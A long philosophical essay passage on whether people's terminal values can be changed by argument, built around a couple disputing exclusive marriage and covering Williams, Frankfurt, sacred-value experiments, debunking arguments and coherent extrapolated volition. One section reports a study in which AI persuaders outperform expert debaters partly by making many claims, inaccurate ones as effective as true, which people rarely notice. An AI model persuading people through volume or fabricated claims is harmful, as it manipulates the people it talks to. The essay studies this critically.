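Even if Korsgaard is right about all of this, Ben would need a principle of reason that counts against exclusive marriage, and it is hard to see what that would be. He could say that Ana treats him as a possession, but she could reply that he made a promise and now wants an exception for himself, a complaint at least as Kantian as his.

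Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, reply differently. The philosopher Richard Chappell gives one version in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He imagines Bob, who insists that abortion is wrong even though this conflicts with other things he says, and whose mind nothing short of brain surgery could change. Chappell holds that morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents, so Bob can be mistaken even if he can never see it. On this view, either Ana or Ben could be wrong about exclusivity even if no argument would ever persuade them. Realism implies that the question has an answer, but the assistant would still have to find it, and would need some premise about value that Ana might reject. Examples in which a person "obviously" has a reason whatever he wants don't help much. *The Doctrine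 of Internal Reasons* points out that they convince only people who already share the intuition.

### Reasoning about ends

Several philosophers give argument a larger role while keeping Williams's starting point. Aurel Kolnai titled an essay "Deliberation Is of Ends", and Williams credits him with noticing that just learning that one thing causes another isn't yet practical reasoning. A woman who learns that both the train and the bus go to the coast still has to decide which suits her, and that depends on what else she cares about.

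An end is often too vague to act on until someone works out what it involves. Henry Richardson's *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle to explain how a person can do this without being arbitrary. She should specify the end in the way that best fits all her other ends, some of which she may notice only when she faces a particular situation. Richardson (1994) later defended the view that we can determine our ends rationally, and considered how people might deliberate about ends together. That would be useful to Ana and Ben, although what best fits her ends may not best fit his.

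Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, asks how anyone could rationally choose an end that she then pursues for its own sake. He imagines Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she comes to care about surgery for itself. She chose surgery because she wanted a career, but that isn't why she pursues it now. Schmidtz calls her original goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. He says choosing a spouse works similarly, though people mostly come to love someone gradually instead of deciding to.

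Kate's wish for a career seems to need a justification too. Schmidtz treats it as one way of finding something to live for, which helps people survive. We start out simply wanting to survive, but once we have things to live for, we also have reasons to survive. The ends therefore support each other in a circle. He compares the original desire to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind.

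This is a good answer to anyone who thinks final ends are always beyond justification. It's less of an answer to Williams, because the process still starts from a desire the person happens to have. It also won't settle much between Ana and Ben, since an exclusive marriage and an open one can both give someone something to live for. But the assistant could use it to ask Ana what she wanted when she settled on this kind of marriage, and whether it still gives her that. If she wanted safety at twenty-two and now feels safe, the reason for her choice has gone. But she may have come to love exclusivity itself in the meantime, as Kate came to love surgery.

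People have some ends they never chose. Schmidtz says these have "normative inertia", meaning that we need no reason to have them but do need one to reject them. If Ana's value is one of these, it's up to Ben to find a reason against it, and her inability to defend it doesn't count as one.

### Commitments that do not wait for an argument

Harry Frankfurt goes further, arguing in a passage that Schmidtz quotes that a person can't begin to ask what her ends should be unless she already cares about some things. Otherwise, she would have nothing to judge the options by. He adds that the things she cares about can change over time.

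Frankfurt also thought that some of the things we care about limit what we can bring ourselves to do. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she can't go through with it. Nothing physically stops her, but she can't will it, and on reflection she doesn't want to be able to. In contrast, the woman who checks her front door four times every night would be glad to be rid of the habit. Ana might be like the mother. She could accept every step of Ben's case, agree to try an open marriage, and discover on the first Thursday evening that she can't live with it. Frankfurt's view suggests that she would have learned something about what she cares about, and needn't conclude that she was too weak to follow a good argument.

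Williams makes a related point about a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would have the man reason that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams says this gives him "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that knowing it was her would be enough. The example fits his general view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes as a conviction that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture.

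The drowning case is persuasive about what the man thinks during the emergency, but he could still wonder at another time whether he neglects strangers. Likewise, Ana can turn down a flirtation without consulting a theory of marriage and still listen when Ben asks her to think again. Frankfurt's point is also limited, because a person may be unable to will otherwise and still be wrong. A father may care so much about his religion that he finds it unthinkable to speak to a daughter who married outside it, but that doesn't make his silence any better for her.

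### Four things an argument can do

Suppose Ana agrees to hear Ben out. What he tells her could work in four ways.

An argument could correct a factual premise. Ana's idea of marriage comes from her grandparents, who she believes were faithful to each other for fifty years. Her value may depend on that belief even if it is terminal. Then Ben finds letters showing that her grandmother had a lover for most of that time and that her grandfather knew and was content. Ana might realise that she had admired their kindness to each other, not their exclusivity. Or she might say that they fell short of something she still wants. The letters give her a reason to drop the value only if it depended on her mistaken belief, and she may have to read them to find out whether it did.

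An argument could expose a conflict between values. Last year Ana told her sister, whose jealous husband was bullying her, that nobody has a say over whom another adult loves. Ben reminds her of this. She now has a reason to revise something, but not necessarily her view of marriage, because she may decide that she put the point to her sister too broadly. Williams describes this kind of deliberation as working out which of two things one gives more weight to, and notes that it doesn't require a common unit for measuring them.

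An argument could make a vague value specific. Ana has never said exactly what exclusivity excludes. Ben asks about dinner with a woman he likes, then about dancing, and then about falling in love with someone he never touches. She finds that she wouldn't mind the dancing, but would be devastated if he turned to someone else first when his mother died. Perhaps the exclusivity she wants is being the person he turns to first. If so, some of what he wants may be compatible with it. But Ben has an interest in the result, and a long enough series of supposed clarifications can replace a value rather than interpret it. One check is whether Ana recognises the specific version as what she had meant.

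An argument could also change Ana's value without giving her a reason to change it. Ben might raise the subject every night until she is too tired to object, or phrase his view so elegantly that she feels provincial for disagreeing. She would then stop valuing exclusivity without having learned anything that counts against it. Her case would be like that of Owen Wingrave if his family had talked him into the army with moving speeches, which Williams treats as the wrong way to acquire a reason.

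Correcting a premise, exposing a conflict and making a value specific all start from something Ana already accepts, so even a Humean can say that they give her a reason, whereas wearing her down doesn't. But the boundary between what gives her a reason and what merely changes her mind isn't sharp. Williams holds that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and regards this vagueness as a strength of his account. A novel about a happy open marriage might help Ana imagine a life she had never properly considered, or it might only make that life look glamorous, and it could affect her sister differently. So an assistant can't tell from the wording alone whether an argument would give Ana a reason, and experiments that measure how far people's opinions move don't by themselves settle this either.

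One first-person report shows how hard the sorting can be even for the person who holds the value. In *Unknown knowns*, an essay on monogamy, the writer recalls assuming that people could have only one romantic relationship at a time. When a chance to date someone arose, the writer asked what was so great about monogamy, "couldn't come up with any particularly compelling answers", and arranged a second date. After trying both kinds of relationship, the writer reports being happier and a better partner when polyamorous, and describes the earlier view as a default setting.

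If that's right, monogamy was never a terminal value for the writer, only a habit of thought that looked like one. The best evidence for this is that the writer seems to have given up monogamy without much sense of loss. Finding no compelling answer doesn't show it, since Ana can't give one either. The attraction that prompted the question wasn't evidence against monogamy, although people can ask good questions for self-interested reasons. Being happier without monogamy is a good reason to give it up for someone who wanted it because it seemed the way to be happy. It would mean less to Ana, who might agree that she would be happier without monogamy and still want it. People who ask the same question and find that they do care about monogamy are probably less likely to write an essay about it.

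### Does explaining a value undermine it?

Suppose Ben also tells Ana, correctly, that sexual jealousy evolved because it helped her ancestors have more surviving children, and that her parents and her church taught her to call it love. Many people would feel that he had weakened her position, even though he hasn't shown that her values conflict. He also hasn't corrected any belief she had about marriage, since she never had a view about where her feelings came from.

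A debunking argument challenges a belief by showing that whatever caused it doesn't track the truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have worked even if the belief were false. An evolutionary debunking argument likewise claims that natural selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track the truth about what is valuable. Some versions target every moral value, while others target only a few, such as the wish for retribution. Dale and Saad stress that the standing of all these arguments is extremely controversial.

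The pill matters because there are facts about baobab trees that could make the belief false. If Ana thinks that open marriages are wrong for everyone, whatever anyone feels about them, she is claiming to know a similar fact about marriage, and Ben's explanation gives her some reason to doubt that she does. If she only says that she wants an exclusive marriage, it's much less clear what she could have got wrong. Dale and Saad compare this case to etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk table manners by explaining their history, because our attitudes determine what counts as good manners.

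Even so, learning where her value came from could give Ana a reason to drop it. Dale and Saad consider the view that moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would settle into after reflection with full information. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if he reflected on how evolution had produced it. On that view, evidence about the belief's evolutionary origin is evidence against it. Similarly, the origin of Ana's value matters if it would matter to her on reflection.

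In his essay, Yudkowsky similarly thinks people can be wrong about their own terminal values, because nobody has direct access to everything their moral outlook implies. His example is Bob, who was raised a Christian and now rejects that influence. Bob believes his opposition to abortion follows from the values he still accepts, but he hasn't noticed that it still depends on his upbringing. He is therefore mistaken by his own standards. Yudkowsky mentions that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word.

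So the assistant would need to know what Ana thinks of the influences that shaped her. Perhaps her mother taught her that a wife must keep her husband from straying, and Ana has long thought most of her mother's advice about men was harmful. Learning that her value came from that advice could then give her a reason to distrust it. But if she learned the value by watching her parents look after each other, learning this may make her more attached to it. In both cases the history gives her a reason only through something else she cares about, as Williams would expect. If hearing the history only makes her embarrassed about being jealous, it has caused a change without giving her a reason for it.

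The argument also applies to more than Ben intends. Evolution presumably had as much to do with his interest in other women as with Ana's jealousy, and he learned from somebody to call that interest freedom. If such origins discredited a value, they would discredit nearly everything that either of them cares about. Dale and Saad warn of a similar danger for AI systems. Engineers might train a system to accept one plausible debunking argument, for instance that human favouritism towards our own species comes from tribal instincts. The system might then apply the same reasoning to everything else with tribal roots, and reject well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

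## What happens when people are argued with about values they hold sacred?

If Ben argues with Ana about exclusivity, he may change one of her beliefs, judgements or values. She may come to believe that open marriages last longer than she had thought, stop judging him for raising the subject, or stop caring whether her own marriage is exclusive. If someone asked her before and after the argument how strongly she approved of open marriage, her answer could change by the same amount in each case.

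Psychologists have offered people a price for a sacred value, asked them to find exceptions to it, and rebutted their reasons for a moral judgement. More recently, researchers have used language models to generate the arguments. Most of these experiments recorded only what people said soon afterwards, so it takes care to tell whether anyone's values changed.

### Offering a price

In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them to judge a list of deals. Five were ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine were trades that American law forbade, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, the students' outrage averaged 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the forbidden ones. The libertarians hardly minded either kind, so whether a person finds a trade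 outrageous depends partly on their political group.

The students also rated how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who answered before reading the list averaged about 4.4 out of 7, while those who had just read it averaged about 5.6. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that even thinking about such trades makes people feel contaminated and want to reaffirm the value. They concede that the list may instead have made the threat of such markets look more real. This should worry Ben, because under either explanation people were more eager to defend the value after reading about trades that violated it.

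In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Participants were more outraged when the director found the decision hard and took a long time over it (4.5) than when he found it easy (3.2). This was true even when he saved the boy. In another version, where he had one liver for two dying children, long deliberation reduced the outrage from 4.4 to 3.2.

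The participants were judging a stranger, so their answers show how they thought a decent person should deliberate, not how they would behave themselves. But the result matters for an assistant that helps couples by listing pros and cons. If Ana thinks Ben is asking her to weigh their marriage against his convenience, the list may offend her. If she thinks she has to choose between fidelity and keeping her family together, she may expect the assistant to weigh them slowly. The options could be the same in both cases. Tetlock later observed that people often accept an outrageous trade once someone describes it as tragic, so an assistant could probably change Ana's answer by redescribing the choice, without telling her anything new.

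Tetlock's participants had little at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put comparable trades to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students living in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone surveyed opposed the compromises. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they would refuse a compromise however much their own people stood to gain. About 80 per cent of the refugees, 54 per cent of the students and 46 per cent of the settlers met this definition.

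Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one plain version, for example, the students considered giving up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem in return for two states. A sweetened version added $1,000 a year for ten years for every Palestinian family. In a symbolic version, Israel paid nothing but formally declared that it was giving up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank.

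As an economist would expect, adding money made people who weren't absolutists less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence, and this also happened in versions where the added benefit was a life free from war. The symbolic concession, in contrast, softened absolutists' reactions. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell to a quarter of their level under the plain deal, which would reduce a one-in-two chance to one in five. Among Palestinian students, the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly halved. The concession didn't seem to work by making people more confident that the deal would succeed.

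None of this shows that anyone gave up a sacred value. People who are less furious about a deal may still reject it, and these people were reacting to hypothetical deals in a survey. A simpler explanation is that their values didn't change, but accepting the deal would have meant something different once the other side had also given up something it held sacred. A marriage is very different from that conflict, but Ben might do worse by offering Ana a bigger house than by admitting that he is asking her to release him from a promise.

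### Asking for exceptions

Ginges and colleagues took people at their word when they said no benefit would be great enough. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people mean it. They call sacred values "protected values", and people who hold one are supposed to refuse even the smallest loss of it. They ran seven experiments with roughly 50 people each, many of them students.

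In the first, Leshner read out 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, electing a politician who had made racist comments, or taking dying patients' organs without consent. In 57 per cent of cases, people said no benefit could justify the action. She then asked them to try to imagine a benefit that would. They succeeded for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but changed only about a tenth of their original answers.

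A later experiment with 63 participants added a comparison. Some looked for exceptions to all eight actions on a list, some to half of them, and some simply answered the same questions twice. Among people who worked on half the list, the share of "never" answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent for the actions they had thought about and barely changed for the others. Across the experiment, people looked for exceptions to 51 of their own "never" answers and found 33. They withdrew 17 of those 33 answers but still said "never" for the other 16, even though they had just named an exception.

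That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because most of the exceptions sacrificed some of a thing to save more of the same thing. For example, someone who would let two species die out to save twenty hasn't agreed to trade species for something else, and may be showing how much she cares about them. In an old American survey, 89 per cent of people believed in free speech for all whatever their views, but only 29 per cent would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. Baron and Leshner allow that these answers could also be consistent, since respondents may have thought that free speech doesn't include a right to airtime.

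Small risks provide a stricter test. If the loss of a species were infinitely bad, any chance $p$ of causing it would be infinitely bad too, because $p \times (-\infty) = -\infty$ for any $p > 0$. In the sixth experiment, 49 people acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, such as causing an extinction or killing one eater in a million. Some said they could accept the wheat only if there were no chance of a particular harm, which counted as a protected value. Yet when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time if the chance of that harm was one in ten million, and 7.5 per cent of the time if it was one in ten. People without a protected value approved it 86 and 34 per cent of the time at the same two risks.

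People may treat one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in their last experiment, from one instance to 125. A person who held the value absolutely shouldn't care about the number of instances, but people with protected values responded to it about as much as people without them.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggest that looking for exceptions could serve as a kind of cognitive therapy for people whose values block an agreement. They have good evidence that people who say "never" will usually allow some exception. This doesn't show that the underlying values are weak, and they acknowledge that someone who has yielded may still demand a very large benefit. By their test, Ana yields as soon as she admits that she would put up with an affair to save Ben's life, but she's as devoted to exclusivity as she was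 before.

"Therapy" is a loaded word for people who have nothing wrong with them. When Baron and Leshner let participants qualify their answers in several ways, such as allowing exceptions to save a life, participants still answered about a third of the time that no situation could make the action acceptable. The researchers didn't check later whether people who had changed their answers kept the new ones. The topics were mostly forests, dolphins and factories, which were central to few participants' lives.

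These results fit with those of Ginges and colleagues better than they seem to. Baron and Leshner asked people to look for exceptions to their own values, and nobody stood to gain from the answers, whereas the settlers and refugees were responding to an adversary's terms. Someone may know that her "never" has exceptions and still refuse to reveal them to a person who wants a concession. Ben would then be a bad choice to ask Ana for her exceptions, since he wants to use them.

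### Rebutting the reasons

Baron and Leshner's participants could say what would change their minds, but Ana can't say why she holds her view, beyond "that is what marriage is". Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people keep a strong moral judgement they can't justify.

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) introduced the idea that people can hold on to a moral judgement they can't justify. In its best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to have sex once while travelling abroad. They use two forms of contraception, and no harm comes of it. Most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or emotional damage until they remember there wasn't any. Eventually, many say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. The share of participants who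 said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20 per cent to 32 per cent after an experimenter argued against everyone's reasons.

Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, Ben could rebut every reason Ana offers without changing her judgement, because it never depended on them. This would fit a pre-rational value well. But the argument did change some people's answers, and the original study had only about 30 students. It appeared as a report from the psychology department at Lund University. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, found that the direct evidence for dumbfounding was still limited to that study.

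Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that many participants did have reasons. Readers don't have to believe a story's stipulation that nobody came to harm. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings nearly always ends badly may still think so about Julie and Mark, and the experimenter doesn't rebut her reason by repeating the stipulation. Royzman and colleagues identified 14 people who had no supporting reason of this kind, and only 3 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* treat this as a claimed failure to replicate the original finding. Fourteen people are too few to settle much, but the original sample wasn't large either. Other critics add that some participants may have taken "Is it OK?" as a question about what society allows.

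This objection applies to many arguments between couples. Ben tells Ana that nobody will get hurt. She says that isn't the point but can't say what is. She may hold a value that doesn't depend on harm, or she may not believe him. If she doesn't believe him, she has a factual belief she hasn't stated, and how a year of dating went for couples like them might matter to her a great deal.

In some later experiments on dumbfounding, participants memorise a string of letters and digits before reading about Julie and Mark, which leaves them less attention for the story. Haidt and Björklund reported that a distraction like this left more people dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements or how easily they were persuaded. The lecture notes cite McHugh and colleagues (2023) as further evidence that distraction has an effect. If it does, finding reasons takes effort, and some people who can't give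 a reason may have one they would find if they weren't distracted. But the unchanged judgements favour Haidt's view that people weren't relying on those reasons when they judged.

How well people can explain a moral judgement also depends on whether they are asked about the act or the person. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often dumbfounded about acts that were offensive but harmless than about harmful ones. They had less trouble with the offensive acts when they had to justify a judgement of the person's character. So Ana may be unable to say why open marriage is wrong but still have plenty to say about the character of a husband who asks for one on their anniversary. An assistant that asked her only about the rule would underestimate how much she could explain.

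### Arguing with a language model

In the dumbfounding studies, a single experimenter argued from a script about an invented case. A language model can respond to whatever a person says and draw on far more facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

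In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the first experiment, ordinary people moved participants by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

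The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with it as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader made things up.

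These experiments measured agreement with policies, not values. A person's agreement can change with her beliefs about what a policy would do while her values stay the same. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, which suits that kind of change. They also let the human debaters vote on which proposals to use, and the debaters picked those they expected to argue most persuasively. That was a fair way to give the humans their best chance, but it probably favored topics on which opinions are easier to change than on those where people refuse to bargain.

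In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But appealing to someone's values to win support for a policy is different from trying to change those values.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test with real money, giving participants a one-pound bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more. When the researchers gave participants another pound about four and a half months later, they detected no lasting effect from either kind of persuader, so the larger donations may not mean that the AI had made people care more about children abroad.

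The changes in attitude also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their proposals again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the remaining AI effect is hard to explain if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

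Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used conversations with an AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. These are factual beliefs, so a lasting effect tells us little about whether argument changes terminal values. Closer to Ana's case, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied moral advice from AI, and according to their title, people "defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly". Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can change someone's moral stance. But a person who defers has changed her judgement about what to do, possibly because she thinks the adviser knows better, and she may still value the same things.

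### What a changed answer shows

Suppose Ana talks to the assistant for 15 minutes and then rates open marriage 13 points higher. She may have learned something true or false about how long such marriages last, or she may have found the assistant's confidence hard to resist. If she resembles the people in the policy experiments, most of the change will disappear within a year. That wouldn't prove that she had returned to her real values, because she might just have forgotten what the assistant told her.

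A better test would be to ask Ana what she would give up to keep a marriage exclusive if she already knew it was safe. The assistant could ask before the conversation, right after it and again some months later. If her rating rises but this answer stays the same, the argument probably changed a belief about marriages. If she would give up less, both right after the conversation and months later, her value has probably changed.

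Even a lasting change wouldn't show that she had been making a mistake. Whether she was mistaken depends on what changed her mind, and false claims seem to change people's minds about as well as true ones.

Ana's refusal to trade doesn't show that the value is fixed. The settlers who grew angrier when offered money grew calmer when the other side gave something up, and people who say "never" to a researcher can often think of an exception a few minutes later. If Ana tells the assistant that nothing would make up for Ben's Thursday evenings, it shouldn't respond with an offer. But it still doesn't know whether she would find exceptions if she looked for them herself and nobody was waiting to use them.

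## Would better-informed people agree on how to live?

The persuasion experiments measured what people said after about 15 minutes with someone who wanted to change their minds. A more hopeful idea is that Ana and Ben would agree if they both knew the facts, had heard every good argument and understood their own feelings. If so, an AI could act on that agreement now, without either of them having to win the quarrel. The best-known version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for an AI far more capable than any person.

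### From a request to a volition

In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond, thinks it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have asked for his "volition". Extrapolation means starting from the decision and working out the volition.

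A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions for extrapolating people's values. One is knowledge, as with the boxes. Another is argument: a man who wants revenge on a rival family might change his mind after a long discussion of what revenge does to a civilisation. The third is self-knowledge. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes his motives are good, might change his mind if he saw how bitter he feels towards the people who wear them.

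Yudkowsky's 2004 paper also takes account of who people wish they were. In one example, Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Without it, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The paper also extrapolates people's values together, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

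Such predictions can fail because they are too uncertain, which the paper calls "spread", or because a person's wishes contradict each other, which it calls "muddle". "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If the distance is short, she would agree as soon as someone told her, but if it is long, she would find the result incomprehensible.

The AI then compares everyone's extrapolated wishes and acts where they agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. It should not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings, because they would still like different ones. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, the designers would probably have chosen a bad way to extrapolate. Arbital also describes CEV as far too difficult a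 goal for the first very powerful AI.

### Why a no counts for more than a yes

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if we added up how strongly people cared, 60 people who cared one unit each would lose to 10 who cared seven units each.

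The proposal also makes it easier to block an action than to require one. Strong opposition can cancel agreement more easily than support can create it, and the AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer everyone into such a set. With a hundred possible futures, ruling one out by mistake leaves 99, while steering into one by mistake loses the other 99. The difference grows as the AI considers future selves more remote from who we are now. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that very remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

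When nobody can predict what people would decide, the AI should keep their options open and wait for them to decide. If the predictions become too chaotic, an AI early in its development should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky is less committed to these safeguards later in the same paper. He intends CEV as a starting point that would first work out what system people would want to replace it with. He worries that rules requiring compromise would make a poor starting design too hard to replace, so he concludes that the rules about blocking and requiring might not belong in that design. He also concedes that 80 per cent of humanity, if they formed one coherent group, might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He calls this "a real possibility" and refuses to prohibit it in advance, because he doesn't trust programmers to choose the right list of rights.

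### Ana, Ben and Carl after extrapolation

Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humankind, and thought it should set a few background rules instead of managing individual lives. But three people are enough to show where CEV would help, since each might hold a belief that more information would correct.

| | What a correction could change | What it could leave in place |
|---|---|---|
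| Ana | She expects Ben to fall for someone else and leave. If she is wrong, perhaps a third of her objection goes. | She would want an exclusive marriage even if she knew it was safe. |
| Ben | He assumes he wouldn't mind if Ana loved someone else, but he has never pictured her coming home late. | A life in which he may love only one person still seems less full to him. |
| Carl | He thinks open marriages always end in divorce and damage the children. | He thinks nobody should live that way, even if it harms nobody. |

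Facts alone might end the quarrel. If Ben learned that he would be miserable with jealousy, he might lose interest in the idea. Self-knowledge could also end it, if he realised he had never wanted freedom in general and was only infatuated with one woman at work. Hearing more arguments could help Ana decide whether she still believes what she told her sister, that nobody has a say over whom another adult loves.

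But Ana and Ben might learn all this and still hold everything in the right-hand column. The procedure could then predict how they would change if they grew older together. Couples grow more alike, but Ana might adopt Ben's view because she understood it better or because she was tired of arguing. The designers, or the extrapolated people themselves, would have to decide which of these influences to include. Yudkowsky says that CEV may leave out social influences that aren't worth extrapolating, but choosing which to leave out requires a judgement about what makes a change of mind a good one.

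If Ana, Ben and Carl would still disagree when better informed, they would probably still agree on some things. Ana and Ben both want to stay together, and neither wants to be deceived. Even Carl may not want anyone to force them. An AI could act on these wishes, for example by correcting Ben's idea of how long such arrangements last. It couldn't push them towards an open marriage, which Ana opposes, an exclusive one, which Ben opposes, or a divorce, which they both oppose, so it would leave all three possible. Ana and Ben would be better informed but would still disagree about their marriage.

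This is a sensible result for an AI powerful enough to impose any of the three. It's less useful to an assistant that Ana has asked to write a letter telling Ben to stop seeing his friend. If the assistant writes the letter, it helps Ana, and if it refuses, Ben goes on seeing the friend without having to answer her. For two people who want different kinds of juice but can carry only one, Arbital suggests choosing a juice they both like. If there isn't one, they can toss a coin to decide who gets a juice they like, provided the other person finds it at least barely acceptable. But Ana and Ben each find the other's kind of marriage unacceptable, and neither would feel bound by a coin toss.

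### When opposition to gay marriage is itself the value

One objection to CEV is that the right-hand column contains most of what people disagree about. The usual example is gay marriage. On this view, opponents value gay people not marrying for its own sake, rather than because they expect gay marriage to have bad results. Even perfectly informed opponents would therefore still oppose it, and CEV would have to overrule someone or do nothing.

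Defenders of CEV reply that many opponents do rely on a factual belief, namely that God forbids such marriages. If no such God exists, extrapolation will correct that belief, and their opposition should end.

Religion clearly explains some of the disagreement. In an old American survey, the Pew Research Center found that nearly 80 per cent of people who went to religious services at least once a week opposed gay marriage, compared with 46 per cent of those who seldom or never went. That is a large gap, but 46 per cent is still a lot of opposition. Some of the people who seldom or never went presumably believed in God anyway, and others may have held false beliefs about, say, how children of gay couples turn out. We can't tell from the survey how many would have kept their view without beliefs like these.

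A value that came from a religious belief may also outlast that belief, like the food taboo in Dewey's example. A man who loses his faith may still feel uncomfortable when two men marry, and he may or may not decide that his discomfort matters. The reply works only if his opposition to same-sex marriage still depends on his faith.

The reply also assumes an answer to the religious question. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who accept CEV because they expect everyone to embrace Islam once they know enough. An atheist might accept CEV because she expects well-informed people to reject religion. Arbital treats this as one of CEV's attractions, and compares it to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out. The comparison works for the existence of God, since God either exists or doesn't. It works for marriage only if everyone is asking the same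 question about it, and Arbital says it's unlikely that all humans share the same underlying moral questions.

American opposition has fallen far since that survey, so it clearly wasn't fixed for everyone. But some people got to know a gay couple and lost a false belief, others followed their friends, and some of the firmest opponents died. Only the first group clearly changed in the way the reply describes. Yudkowsky notes that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Most of us now think later generations learned something. But an abolitionist who foresaw the change might have called it decay, and an AI built in 1800 would have needed a way to tell learning from decay without assuming our answer.

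The reply is probably right about many opponents of gay marriage, but it gives no reason to think it's right about all of them. The objection holds if even some of them would keep their view after every correction. Those people wouldn't necessarily get their way, since gay couples' strong wish to marry should count heavily against imposing a ban. But where a ban already exists, leaving the disagreement alone might also leave the ban in place.

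### The order of arguments

Ana might want different things after hearing every argument, depending on the order in which she heard them. So far we have assumed that she would want the same thing whatever the order.

Imagine Ana at twenty-two, with no settled view of marriage. She is about to hear two principles, and each would strike her as true if she heard it alone:

- **Promise:** a promise between two adults binds them until both agree to end it.
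- **Freedom:** nobody may tell another adult whom to love.

She accepts a new principle if it fits what she already believes. If it conflicts, she accepts it with an exception that removes the conflict.

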